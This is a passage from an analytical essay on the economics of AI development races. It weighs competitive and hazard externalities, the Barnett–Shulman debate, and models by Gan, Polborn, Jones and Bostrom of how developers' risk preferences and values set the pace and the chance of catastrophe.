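| Everyone affected | 0.05 plus whatever the public gains | 10.00 | Only if the public gains more than 9.95 |

The developer is right to take the step by its own standards, but the step goes against the three developers' joint interest for two reasons. First, it adds 0.20 to the expected losses of the two rivals, who have 20 at stake between them, and the developer doesn't count those losses (the hazard externality). Second, the developer takes 0.35 from the rivals (the contest effect).

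The harm to the public is a separate externality. It comes to 9.70 here, and would be larger if it included all the future people who would never be born. The developers' joint interest excludes this harm, but it outweighs everything else when everyone affected is counted. If the three developers merged into one company, the hazard externality and the contest effect would disappear, and the company would refuse this step. But it would accept the same added risk for 0.50 in new value, because it would expect to lose only 0.30 itself and would still ignore the 9.70 in harm to the public.

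Real developers probably bear an even smaller share of the total loss. If each of eight billion lives is valued at only $100,000, far less than rich countries use when deciding how much to spend on road safety, the total is $800 trillion. A company with $2 trillion at stake would count only 0.25 percent of that. But the people who run the company would die too, and some people think this is enough to make them careful.

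### Do developers already count most of the cost?

Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, described AI development as a coordination problem in which everyone might privately agree that racing without safety guarantees is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while the others race ahead. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, disputed this in the comments. Carl Shulman, who wrote the 2013 race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, argued against Barnett.

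Barnett points out that an AI catastrophe would kill the engineers and investors who caused it and make their shares, worth billions, worthless. He adds that the main benefits of AI, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach nearly everyone, whichever developer came first. If so, a developer acting in its own interest already takes into account many of the harms and benefits to society. Barnett concludes that developers move fast because they think the risk is low or care a lot about growth, so the dispute is about facts and values. He compares the situation to a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a single decision-maker weighs growth against extinction.

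Shulman agrees that developers would die too, but he thinks Barnett overlooks how much each of them gains by being ahead. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent, so it can need to keep up to survive. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with so much power. Shulman says OpenAI exists largely because Elon Musk feared that Google's leaders would control artificial general intelligence. States have similar fears about each other.

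This reply challenges the most important premise. The fact that developers would die doesn't show that they take most of the losses into account, since one person's death is a tiny part of everyone's. Barnett's argument can still work, but only if developers receive an equally tiny part of the gains. A developer who receives a millionth of the gains and bears a millionth of the losses would choose the same speed as society would, despite ignoring nearly all of both. If she receives a tenth of the gains and still bears a millionth of the losses, she'll accept a risk 100,000 times as large as society would. So the disagreement depends mainly on whether the gains from speed are as widely spread as the danger.

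Shulman also argues that each developer counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already creating. These small additions accumulate because when one developer takes a risk to get ahead, its rivals match it. Nobody is then ahead, so another small risk looks as attractive as the last one.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models an extreme case of this, in which each developer decides how far to relax the restrictions on its AI. A looser AI is stronger in competition, but an unknown level of looseness triggers catastrophe. The danger depends only on the loosest AI, because it would reach that level first. A stricter developer can therefore match its loosest rival without adding risk, so every developer ends up as reckless as the one that most wants to win.

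In Polborn's model, a catastrophe kills all the developers, but this may not restrain them much. Consider a case with two developers, where each values winning at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe and the danger rises steadily as they relax their restrictions. If being 10 percent stronger makes a developer about 1.3 times as likely to win as its rival, the paper's formula gives a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. If it makes the developer 17 times as likely to win, the chance is 42 percent. These are the best cases, because dropping all restrictions is also a stable outcome for both developers.

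Barnett later conceded that a slight lead can make the difference between bankruptcy and enormous profits, and that competition speeds up AI progress. But he doubted that the effect was large enough to make the socially best pace much slower than the actual one. He pointed out that executives such as Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella seem to want market share and profits, not control of the world. He also noted that governments can slow AI too much, because politicians get the credit for a restriction while the harm from delay falls on the whole world.

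The point about ordinary executives doesn't help Barnett much. Companies take market share from each other, so the contest effect arises even if executives don't seek power. His point about governments is better. It shows that someone could slow AI down too much for the same kind of reason that developers might speed it up too much, so whether the overall pace is too fast depends on which pressure is stronger. It also depends on how much the public gains from AI. If the public gains a lot, developers who ignore that benefit have one reason to go too slowly.

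Shulman thinks that leaders who expect to build artificial general intelligence would want to take a year or two for safety testing if they had no rivals. He doesn't think most AI companies would want an indefinite worldwide ban, even without competition. Barnett suggested checking whether AI companies lobby for slower progress everywhere. Some of their leaders have at least said they would prefer it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed with him.

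### When a developer's own survival is enough

A thought experiment in the discussion under Sharpe's essay also illustrates the disagreement. Two people can each press a button. The first press has a 10 percent chance of killing them both, and otherwise pays whoever pressed it $1 million. Each further press is 10 percentage points more likely to kill them than the one before.

Suppose each person values their own life at $20 million. The first press brings an expected $0.9 million and costs the presser an expected $2 million, so neither person wants to press. If one presses anyway, the other has even less reason to, because a second press is more dangerous and pays no better. As Barnett would predict, fear of death is enough to stop both of them from pressing.

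Now suppose that each person values their life at $6 million. The first press brings the presser $0.9 million at an expected cost of $0.6 million, so it is worthwhile for them. It also costs the other person an expected $0.6 million, so the pair loses $0.3 million, but the presser has no reason to count the other person's loss. A second press isn't worthwhile for either, since it brings $0.8 million and costs $1.2 million. Both people therefore hurry to press first, even though they agree about every fact and would both die if it went wrong.

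Companies face a similar choice in *Racing to Ruin*, where a company wants to stop only if its rival also stops and the danger is high compared with the profits from going further. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion about states. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, each side prefers mutual restraint to winning once the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent.

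Even when companies stop, they may stop too late. Suppose a year of development raises a company's profits by 12 percent if its rival stands still, while a year of development by the rival lowers them by 8 percent. When both companies advance, profits grow by only 4 percent a year, so they would jointly do best to stop once the danger of catastrophe reaches 4 percent a year. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company compares the danger with the full 12 percent, so both continue until the danger is three times as high as it should be. Each acts as if it expected its rival to stand still, although neither is mistaken about anything.

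### What a month of delay costs

Gan tries to measure how much of the excess speed comes from the contest effect and how much from the hazard externality, using a model of three companies. The companies go through a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. If there is no catastrophe, every company ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. A catastrophe caused by any company's AI leaves them all with nothing.

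To compare the benefit and cost of a company's decision to take one month longer, Gan uses V, the reduction in cumulative hazard if the whole industry takes an extra month. Cumulative hazard is the danger at each moment added up over the period. When it is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe, so a hazard of 0.01 means about a 1 percent chance. Large hazards differ more from the probability, and a 75 percent chance corresponds to a hazard of 1.39.

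With N companies, each company's AI contributes an equal share of the danger, so if one company takes an extra month and the others don't, the danger falls by only V/N.

The delay hurts the company in two ways. The company gets its reward a month later, which reduces its value by the monthly discount rate r, set by Gan at 0.25 percent, or 3 percent a year. The company also becomes less likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by a fixed factor that depends on κ, which measures how much the market rewards arriving early. With Gan's κ of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

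For a company level with its two rivals, falling a month behind lowers the chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points. The prize in Gan's calibration is worth three times B, so this costs the company 0.05B. Its total prospects are worth 2B: its business, plus a one-third chance of a prize worth 3B. Falling a month behind therefore costs it 2.5 percent of everything it hopes to have. In general the cost is

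κ(N − 1)π / N,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half here.

The company accepts the delay if the reduction in danger is at least as large as the two costs together:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π / N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the threshold that a month of delay has to meet. With three companies, Nr is 0.75 percent and the second term is 7.5 percent, so the threshold is 8.25 percent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

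If a common rule makes all three companies take the extra month, the danger falls by the whole of V. No company's position changes relative to the others, so the only loss is from discounting, and the delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25 percent. The racing company will wait a month only if V is at least 8.25 percent, 33 times as much. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that threshold, the hazard externality for another 0.50 and the contest effect for 7.5.

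These hurdles determine how fast the companies go. In the calibration, a month of delay reduces the danger more when research is faster, so companies speed up until V is as large as their hurdle. Racing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 55 months without the contest and 69 under the common rule.

### Why the contest gets 91 percent of the blame, or 39

Gan also works out what would happen without the hazard externality, if each company counted all the danger its research creates for the industry but still tried to beat the others to the prize.

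| What drives the companies apart | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest effect and hazard externality | 8.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest effect only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest effect closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if it is removed second.

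The difference arises because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger wants three times as much protection before it gives up any private advantage, and the prize is its largest private advantage. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points to the company's hurdle, but it would add only 2.5 if the company counted all the danger. Removing either force eliminates the other 5 points, so that reduction is attributed to whichever force is removed first.

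A policy that weakened the contest would do a lot of good in today's race, but much less if another policy had already made companies count the danger to their rivals. A regulator who added up the benefits each policy would have alone would therefore overestimate their combined benefit.

### How much the numbers depend on

Gan assumes that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research and chooses κ to produce that result, so the calibration doesn't measure the contest effect directly. The contest therefore accounts for any speed that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain.

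This matters because underestimating the danger could also explain the speed. All the companies in the model know how dangerous AI is. If they instead thought the cumulative hazard was a tenth of its true size, they would estimate the chance of catastrophe at 13 percent when it is really 75. They would then expect a month of delay to remove about 0.83 percentage points of hazard instead of 8.25. Discounting and the hazard externality already bring their hurdle to 0.75 percentage points, so the contest would have to add less than 0.1 points instead of 7.5. Companies that badly underestimate the danger could therefore race just as fast with hardly any contest between them, so the model shows only that a contest is a possible explanation for the speed.

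The 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff period come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, strict safety rules cut the chance to 40 percent. Gan uses this figure to calculate how much protection extra time provides.

The contest matters less when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. Removing the contest then closes 69 percent of the gap if done first, but only 20 percent if done second. The average is 44 percent, compared with 65 percent in the main case, so the hazard externality matters more than the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the companies would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest.

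If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies choose the assumed level of research. Each month is then more dangerous, so going faster reduces exposure more, and a company would do better either to slow down almost completely or to go as fast as it can. Gan notes that the contest still rewards speed. With κ left at its original value, companies in a 12-month takeoff race as hard as the model allows.

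The 6 percent figure also depends on companies stretching the takeoff period by more than four years under the common rule and spending almost nothing on capability research. If the rule could delay the end of that period by only 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent. The model leaves out what companies earn from customers during the period. Those earnings could make companies more willing to wait, because slower research frees chips for customers, or less willing, because their products would improve more slowly.

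### If everyone published at once

Gan finds that a different change, having every company publish all of its capability findings immediately, would remove both forces. The companies would then all work from the same state of knowledge, so none could get ahead by doing more research, and the contest would end.

The hazard externality would disappear because each company would ignore both the danger its research poses to its rivals and what they gain from it, and the two omissions would cancel out. If one of three companies did a little more research, it would advance the shared technology by a third as much as if all three did. It would therefore add a third of the danger and get a third of the benefit of arriving sooner. The ratio of danger to benefit would be the same for the company as for the whole industry, so the company would choose the industry's preferred speed.

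Barnett's argument works only if the benefits of speed are spread as widely as the danger. Gan's model meets this condition when companies share everything, but not when each keeps its discoveries to itself. Today's leading AI companies keep much of their research secret, which supports Shulman's side of the argument.

Real publication would fall short of the ideal. If companies published after a delay, each would have a head start, and some of the competition would return. They could also keep some research private. A company that published alone would mainly be helping its rivals, so it would have little reason to go first. Gan leaves out what foreign developers might do with the findings, and the model doesn't include people who might misuse them. Even if the three companies published everything, they would still choose the speed that suits them, without counting the harm to the public.

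### How many companies make the race worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, they put more of it into speed, and disaster becomes more likely if one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). Below a critical number of companies, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for them, but above that number they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

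A company may race for a prize that is worth less than nothing to it. In an interview published by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit the company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well join and hope to win. The button game shows this if we change one rule so that only one press is possible. For each of the two people who value their lives at $20 million, pressing has an expected cost of $1.1 million, so neither would do it alone. But someone who expects the other person to press faces an expected loss of $2 million by waiting. Pressing first carries the same danger but offers a chance of the $1 million, so both rush to press, although each would prefer that nobody did.

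Barnett's appeal to self-preservation is weakest in this case. Developers can fear for their own lives and still race if they believe holding back wouldn't make them safer. Companies in this position also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. As Bueno de Mesquita points out in the interview, a rule that binds the whole industry would relieve each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

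In the model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of companies. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, because each can put more into safety as well as speed. Limiting chips or money could therefore make a small group of companies less safe.

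In Polborn's earlier model, a race is safest with a single developer and most dangerous with two. Adding more developers makes it safer again, as long as none of them values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With many rivals, a slightly more reckless developer is still unlikely to win, so it has less to gain from the extra risk, while its own death is just as bad for it however many others die.

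In Gan's model, by contrast, the hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month with two companies to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. The effect of adding companies depends largely on where the danger comes from. Polborn assumes that the most reckless developer creates all of it, so adding equally reckless developers doesn't increase it. Gan's main version holds the industry's total danger at a given speed constant and divides it among the companies, so each controls less of it as their number grows. He also tries a version in which every new company brings its own danger. Individual companies may then slow down as rivals join, but the total danger still rises as the number of companies grows from one to five in every case he calculates. Merging five developers into two would therefore make the race safer if each developer adds its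 own danger, but could make it more dangerous if the most reckless one creates all the danger.

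## Differences in risk tolerance and values

A developer could know the true risk, count every death it might cause, and still think the gamble worth taking. People often call this a "risk preference", a phrase that covers at least five things: how quickly extra wealth loses its value, how impatient someone is, whether people who don't exist yet count, how bad it would be if a rival won, and whether AI replacing humanity would be a loss at all. Two people can disagree about any one of these while agreeing on the other four and on every probability.

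### How much is extra wealth worth?

Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable if γ is 1 (called logarithmic utility), a quarter as valuable if γ is 2, and an eighth as valuable if γ is 3. A higher γ also means less tolerance for risk, because someone who would gain little from a second fortune has little reason to risk the first one for it.

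Chad Jones's model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which Barnett cited, uses this number to work out how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. Jones imagines an AI that, each year it runs, raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1 percent and chose the 10 percent to be generous to AI.

Running the AI for one more year makes every later year 10 percent richer, with a 1 percent chance of losing all those years. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year is worthwhile as long as

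1% × v < 10%,

or in other words as long as v is below 10. In the United States v is about 6, because people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. It therefore makes sense to start. But v rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and another 10 percent does less for them, and they should switch the AI off when v reaches 10.

With logarithmic utility, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, where today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years of growth at 10 percent. With a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is 67 percent, so someone with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

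If γ is 2, v is 7 times consumption, minus 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. The AI should run for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, it should run for less than two and a half years, at a total risk of about 2 percent.

The answer is just as sensitive to the facts. If the AI has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone each year, running it for another year is worthwhile only if v is below 5, and v is already 6. So even the person who would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction would refuse to switch it on.

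Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they first adopt the AI. Without it, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Suppose two developers agree that the risk is 10 percent and that the only benefit is 10 percent growth. The one with a γ of about 1 goes ahead, and the one with a γ of 3 refuses. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts the cutoff for a γ of 2 or 3 at 2 percent or less, which is right for 3 but too low for 2.

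Even infinite wealth adds little when γ is 2 or 3, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. On a scale where death is 0 and life today is 6, the limit for a γ of 2 is 7. Going from 6 to 7 is worth at most a one-in-seven risk of death. Ordinary growth would take people part of the way anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7 percent. With exactly logarithmic utility there is no limit, so infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain death, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

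He suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. In his model, anyone who is already rich and still wants to gamble for more consumption would have to be like that. If γ is 2, a person who consumes ten times the average has a v of 69 and should reject 10 percent growth unless the annual risk is below about 0.14 percent. Billionaires with ordinary preferences should therefore be among the most cautious people. If they know the odds and race anyway, they must be much less risk averse than most people or want something money doesn't already give them.

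### When the prize is a longer life

One such thing is a longer life. In Jones's model, extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do, and a death from AI counts the same as a death from cancer. If AI cut the chance of dying each year from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy would double from 100 years to 200. Someone who valued all years equally would accept up to a 50 percent risk of dying from AI in exchange.

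Jones assumes that people discount the future by 1 percent a year. This has the same effect as adding 1 percentage point to the annual death rate, so a life today is worth 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 years, and the longer life is worth 1/(0.5% + 1%), or about 67. The acceptable risk is then 25 percent. Greater wealth adds only a few points, which is why the results for a γ of 2 and 3 are similar once AI halves death rates.

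Someone more impatient, who discounts the future by 3 percent a year, would accept a risk of only 12.5 percent for the same longer life, because most of the extra years come late. If both people agreed that the risk was 20 percent, only the patient one would go ahead. But impatience can also make people accept more risk. When AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, Jones finds that the acceptable risk for a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if people give the future more weight.

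Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), takes the argument from longer lives much further. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now would therefore give them a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

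(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

At a risk of 97 percent, life expectancy would be 42 years, but everyone would almost certainly die. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk, and 97 percent is only the break-even point for one measure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. He also points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, which suggests that they value later years less than earlier ones. Accounting for a mild version of this attitude, which he takes from health economics, would lower the limit from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

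Some people hold a stronger version, that a life of about seventy years is complete and more years add little, so they should want superintelligence much later. Bostrom thinks these people confuse long life with the illness and loneliness that now come with old age, and that superintelligence could cure those too.

In practice, the choice is more often about when to launch than whether to. Bostrom assumes a steady death rate, which is 2.5 percent a year for people with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. Waiting another year for safety research is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 2.5 percent of its current level. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. The first year of waiting is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent. After nine years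 the risk is 19 percent, and another year would raise the chance of success only from 81 to 83 percent, which is slightly too little to justify waiting.

The model's assumed death rate is about three times too high for the next few years, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

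Bostrom often favours developing artificial general intelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers can make faster progress on safety once they have the real system to study. A developer in a close race might not be able to pause that long, so his argument for speed doesn't justify racing.

People alive today would also choose different launch dates. Suppose the risk is 20 percent now and would be 5 percent in ten years. A 20-year-old will almost certainly live that long, so waiting raises her chance of a very long life from 80 to about 94 percent. For someone with a one-in-three chance of living another ten years, waiting lowers that chance from 80 to 32 percent. They agree about the danger and may value life in the same way, but their life expectancies differ. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally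 prefer an earlier launch.

### Do people who don't exist yet count?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* focuses on existing people and leaves future generations for later work. In the online discussion of the paper, someone defending it conceded that this focus may be only one part of a plausible view.

Two developers who agree on the risks can still choose different launch dates if only one of them counts future people. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, but a fifth of the people alive today would die in the meantime. If only people alive today count, launching now is better, because each of them has a 90 percent chance of a long life, compared with 76 percent if everyone waits. Now suppose that future people count equally and that, if catastrophe is avoided, there will be ten of them for each person alive today. Launching now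 then gives an expected 9.9 long lives for each person alive today, and waiting gives 10.3, so waiting is better.

For the same reason, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should still take more risk than is best for humanity.

Jones found that caring about future people can instead increase the acceptable risk if AI lengthens lives and the only alternative is never to use it, because future people would live longer too. In one simple version, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a 50 percent chance of extinction, no matter how many generations would follow. But future people lose almost nothing if the present generation waits a decade for a safer system, so this exception largely disappears when delay is possible.

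The case for caution doesn't depend entirely on concern for future people. Jones estimated how much a country should spend on reducing an extinction risk of up to 2 percent. The estimates averaged 8 percent of GDP when people cared only about themselves and 18 percent when they were modestly altruistic.

### How bad is a rival's victory?

Suppose a weapon would raise a country's chance of winning a war by 10 percentage points, but might end humanity. Someone who thinks an enemy victory would be half as bad as extinction should accept a risk of up to 5 percent. Someone who thinks it would be a thousandth as bad should accept no more than 0.01 percent.

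Scientists on the Manhattan Project faced this choice in 1942, when they feared that an atomic bomb might make the ocean or the atmosphere explode. As Polborn recounts, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any chance of ending mankind. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued because the calculated risk was slightly lower. If he thought the bomb would raise the chance of victory by 10 percentage points, this limit implies that he considered extinction about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory.

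Polborn calls such a precise estimate of the risk "pure fantasy". An explosion either ignites the atmosphere or doesn't, so the real risk was that the scientists had used the wrong model. He suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate, which would have been high enough to stop the project under Compton's own limit.

Amodei's first reason for continuing, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, depends on a similar comparison. Another developer could accept his estimate of the danger and still stop because it thought living under an authoritarian victor was much better than being dead.

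### Would it be a loss if AI replaced us?

Some people in AI don't think the end of humanity would be a disaster if AI carried on. The best-known example is Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, although much of what the public knows about his views comes from Elon Musk. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), the two argued about it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines became more intelligent than humans, or even more conscious, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental and accused Musk of being biased in favour of his own species, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

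Musk gave a starker version in April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and said Page had predicted a utopia.

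Musk's case presented OpenAI as a charity founded to protect the world from people like Page, so he had a reason to make Page sound extreme. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but the trial was about OpenAI's conduct, not Page's opinions. Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* offers a less partial account. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and says it would be wrong to restrain it. That supports the claim that Page values digital minds highly, but it doesn't show that he would accept everyone alive being killed. If he expected a utopia, he may just have thought the risk was low, which is a belief about the facts.

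The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* records Musk saying in 2025 that he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Someone with this unusual preference counts seeing superintelligence arrive as part of the benefit of building it, and evidence about safety wouldn't change that.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. His reasons were that nobody runs the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. Sutton thinks we should be proud of this, because life that merely copies itself will have given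 rise to designed beings. He says we can choose whether to see them as our offspring or be horrified by them. On another occasion, quoted in the same supplement, he asked listeners to imagine AIs killing everyone and then asked, "is it so bad?"

Sutton also sees a moral problem with keeping powerful AIs under control. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that it would be unethical to treat them as slaves. His views show that respected researchers hold such values, but they don't show that these values drive the race, because he doesn't run any of the leading AI companies.

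Two developers might agree that a step adds a 2 percent risk that conscious, flourishing AIs will replace humanity. One values humans in particular and counts this as a loss of 100. The other thinks the AIs' lives would be just as good, so it counts a loss of only 5, for the upheaval, and takes the step for a gain of 1.

Patel objected to Sutton that kinship with our successors isn't reason enough to hand them the future, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand it to them. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines a fleet of advanced and presumably conscious aliens coming to kill everyone, and predicts that even Page would side with the humans. If that's right, people who welcome successors care about what those successors are like and how they take over. Part of the disagreement is then about facts, because an AI that killed everyone might not be conscious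 or care about anything Page and Sutton would recognise as worthwhile. In that case, the outcome would be a disaster by their standards too.

### How one developer's preference sets everyone's risk

Developers' preferences interact in a race. In Polborn's model, where the loosest AI creates all the danger, each developer loses 1 in a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, it gets π for winning the race and 0 for losing. A developer with a high π cares more about winning, or fears catastrophe less. Compton's first reaction to the atomic bomb corresponds to a π of 0.

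A developer stricter than its loosest rival can loosen to match it without adding danger, so all developers with a π above 0 end up equally loose. A shared level of restraint lasts only if no developer wants to go looser. The developer with the highest π has the most to gain from going looser, so if it doesn't want to, neither do the others. That developer therefore determines the strictest level that can last. Looser levels can also last, because a developer that became stricter alone would only hurt its own chances.

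Suppose the danger rises steadily as developers relax their restrictions, and being 10 percent stronger makes a developer 2.6 times as likely to win as its rival. Two developers that each have a π of 0.01 can keep the chance of catastrophe down to 2.4 percent. If a developer with a π of 0.5 replaces one of them, the lowest risk that can last is 50 percent. The other developer still cares very little about winning, but it cannot make the race safer by itself.

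With the same numbers, two equally eager competitors are more dangerous than a larger group because each gains more from becoming stronger. Becoming 1 percent stronger adds the same danger in each case, but it raises a developer's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points against one equally strong rival, 1.6 points against four and 0.9 against nine.

The benefit of extra rivals is smaller than Polborn's formula implies. If every developer has a π of 0.1, the formula gives a lowest lasting risk of 19 percent with two developers and 14 percent with five. But the formula considers only small changes, and at 14 percent one of the five would gain by becoming much looser than the others. Allowing for such jumps raises the five-developer figure to about 16 percent. New rivals may also be more eager than the existing ones, and one eager newcomer can make a cautious pair much more dangerous.

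Polborn assumes that developers can loosen an AI, making it stronger but more dangerous, at no cost. If they have to pay to do so, he notes, those that care much less about winning than others may hold back. Real developers spend heavily on stronger AIs, so they probably differ more in caution than his model predicts.

### Whose gamble is it?

A person who takes a dangerous job for higher pay isn't necessarily making a mistake. She may know the odds exactly, and people who would turn the job down have no better claim to be right. There is nothing to correct in a preference unless someone can show that it depends on a false belief, such as the belief that any successor to humanity would be conscious, or that it implies choices its holder would reject, as Jones does with logarithmic utility.

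This is a good defence of people who gamble with their own lives, but AI developers also gamble with everyone else's. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that he thinks Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on whether Haggstrom will live to 65 or die in an AI catastrophe. He also finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weak because a patient normally decides whether to have an operation, whereas AI developers in a race decide for everyone, including people who would rather wait. Even Sutton, who welcomes AI succession, told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

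The objection about consent also shows where a difference in preferences becomes an externality. The developer in the earlier example took a step with a 2 percent added risk because it valued the whole loss at 10, while everyone else valued it at 100. Suppose that 1 of the 100 is the developer's own loss and the other 99 falls on other people. If the developer is free to gamble with its own life, it may count its own loss as 0.1 instead of 1. But it has no right to count the other 99 as only 9.9, which leaves out 89.1 of other people's losses. If it values their losses as they do, the expected loss is 2 percent of 99.1, or almost 2. That is more than the gain of 1, so the step fails the test even if the developer's attitude to its own risks stays the same.

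Delay also puts people at risk without their consent. A dying patient who wants superintelligence soon hasn't agreed to wait for the sake of a healthy 20-year-old. If everyone could veto whatever put them at risk, both launching and waiting would be forbidden. Consent therefore can't settle how fast developers should go, but it is a reason not to let one developer's preferences decide for everyone.

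It also can't settle how much future people matter. When a developer undervalues the lives of people alive today, the value those people place on their own lives can replace the developer's. But people whom a catastrophe would prevent from ever existing have no valuations to use, so disagreement about how much their lives would be worth remains a disagreement about values.

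## Why conduct alone does not reveal the cause

When a developer takes a faster step, an outsider can infer only that the developer's gain exceeds its estimate of the added risk multiplied by the loss it takes into account. If the gain is 1, this product must be below 1. An estimated risk of 0.2 percent and a counted loss of 100 give a product of 0.2, as do a risk of 20 percent and a loss of 1.

Watching more choices can reveal the product of the risk the developer believes in and the loss it counts, but not either one separately. Suppose the outsider could offer the same step repeatedly with different gains, and the developer accepted every gain above 0.2 and refused every gain below it. The product must then be 0.2, but the developer could still believe in any risk p, as long as it counted a loss of 0.2/p. Real outsiders know even less, because they also have to guess the gain. A developer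 that badly needs to stay ahead might gain 5 from a step that looks worth 1 to an outsider.

Knowing what a developer believes about the risk would still not show whether it races because others bear the costs or because its values differ. A developer that ignores most of a loss and one that counts all of it but minds it less can make the same choice at every level of risk.

### What a bet assumes

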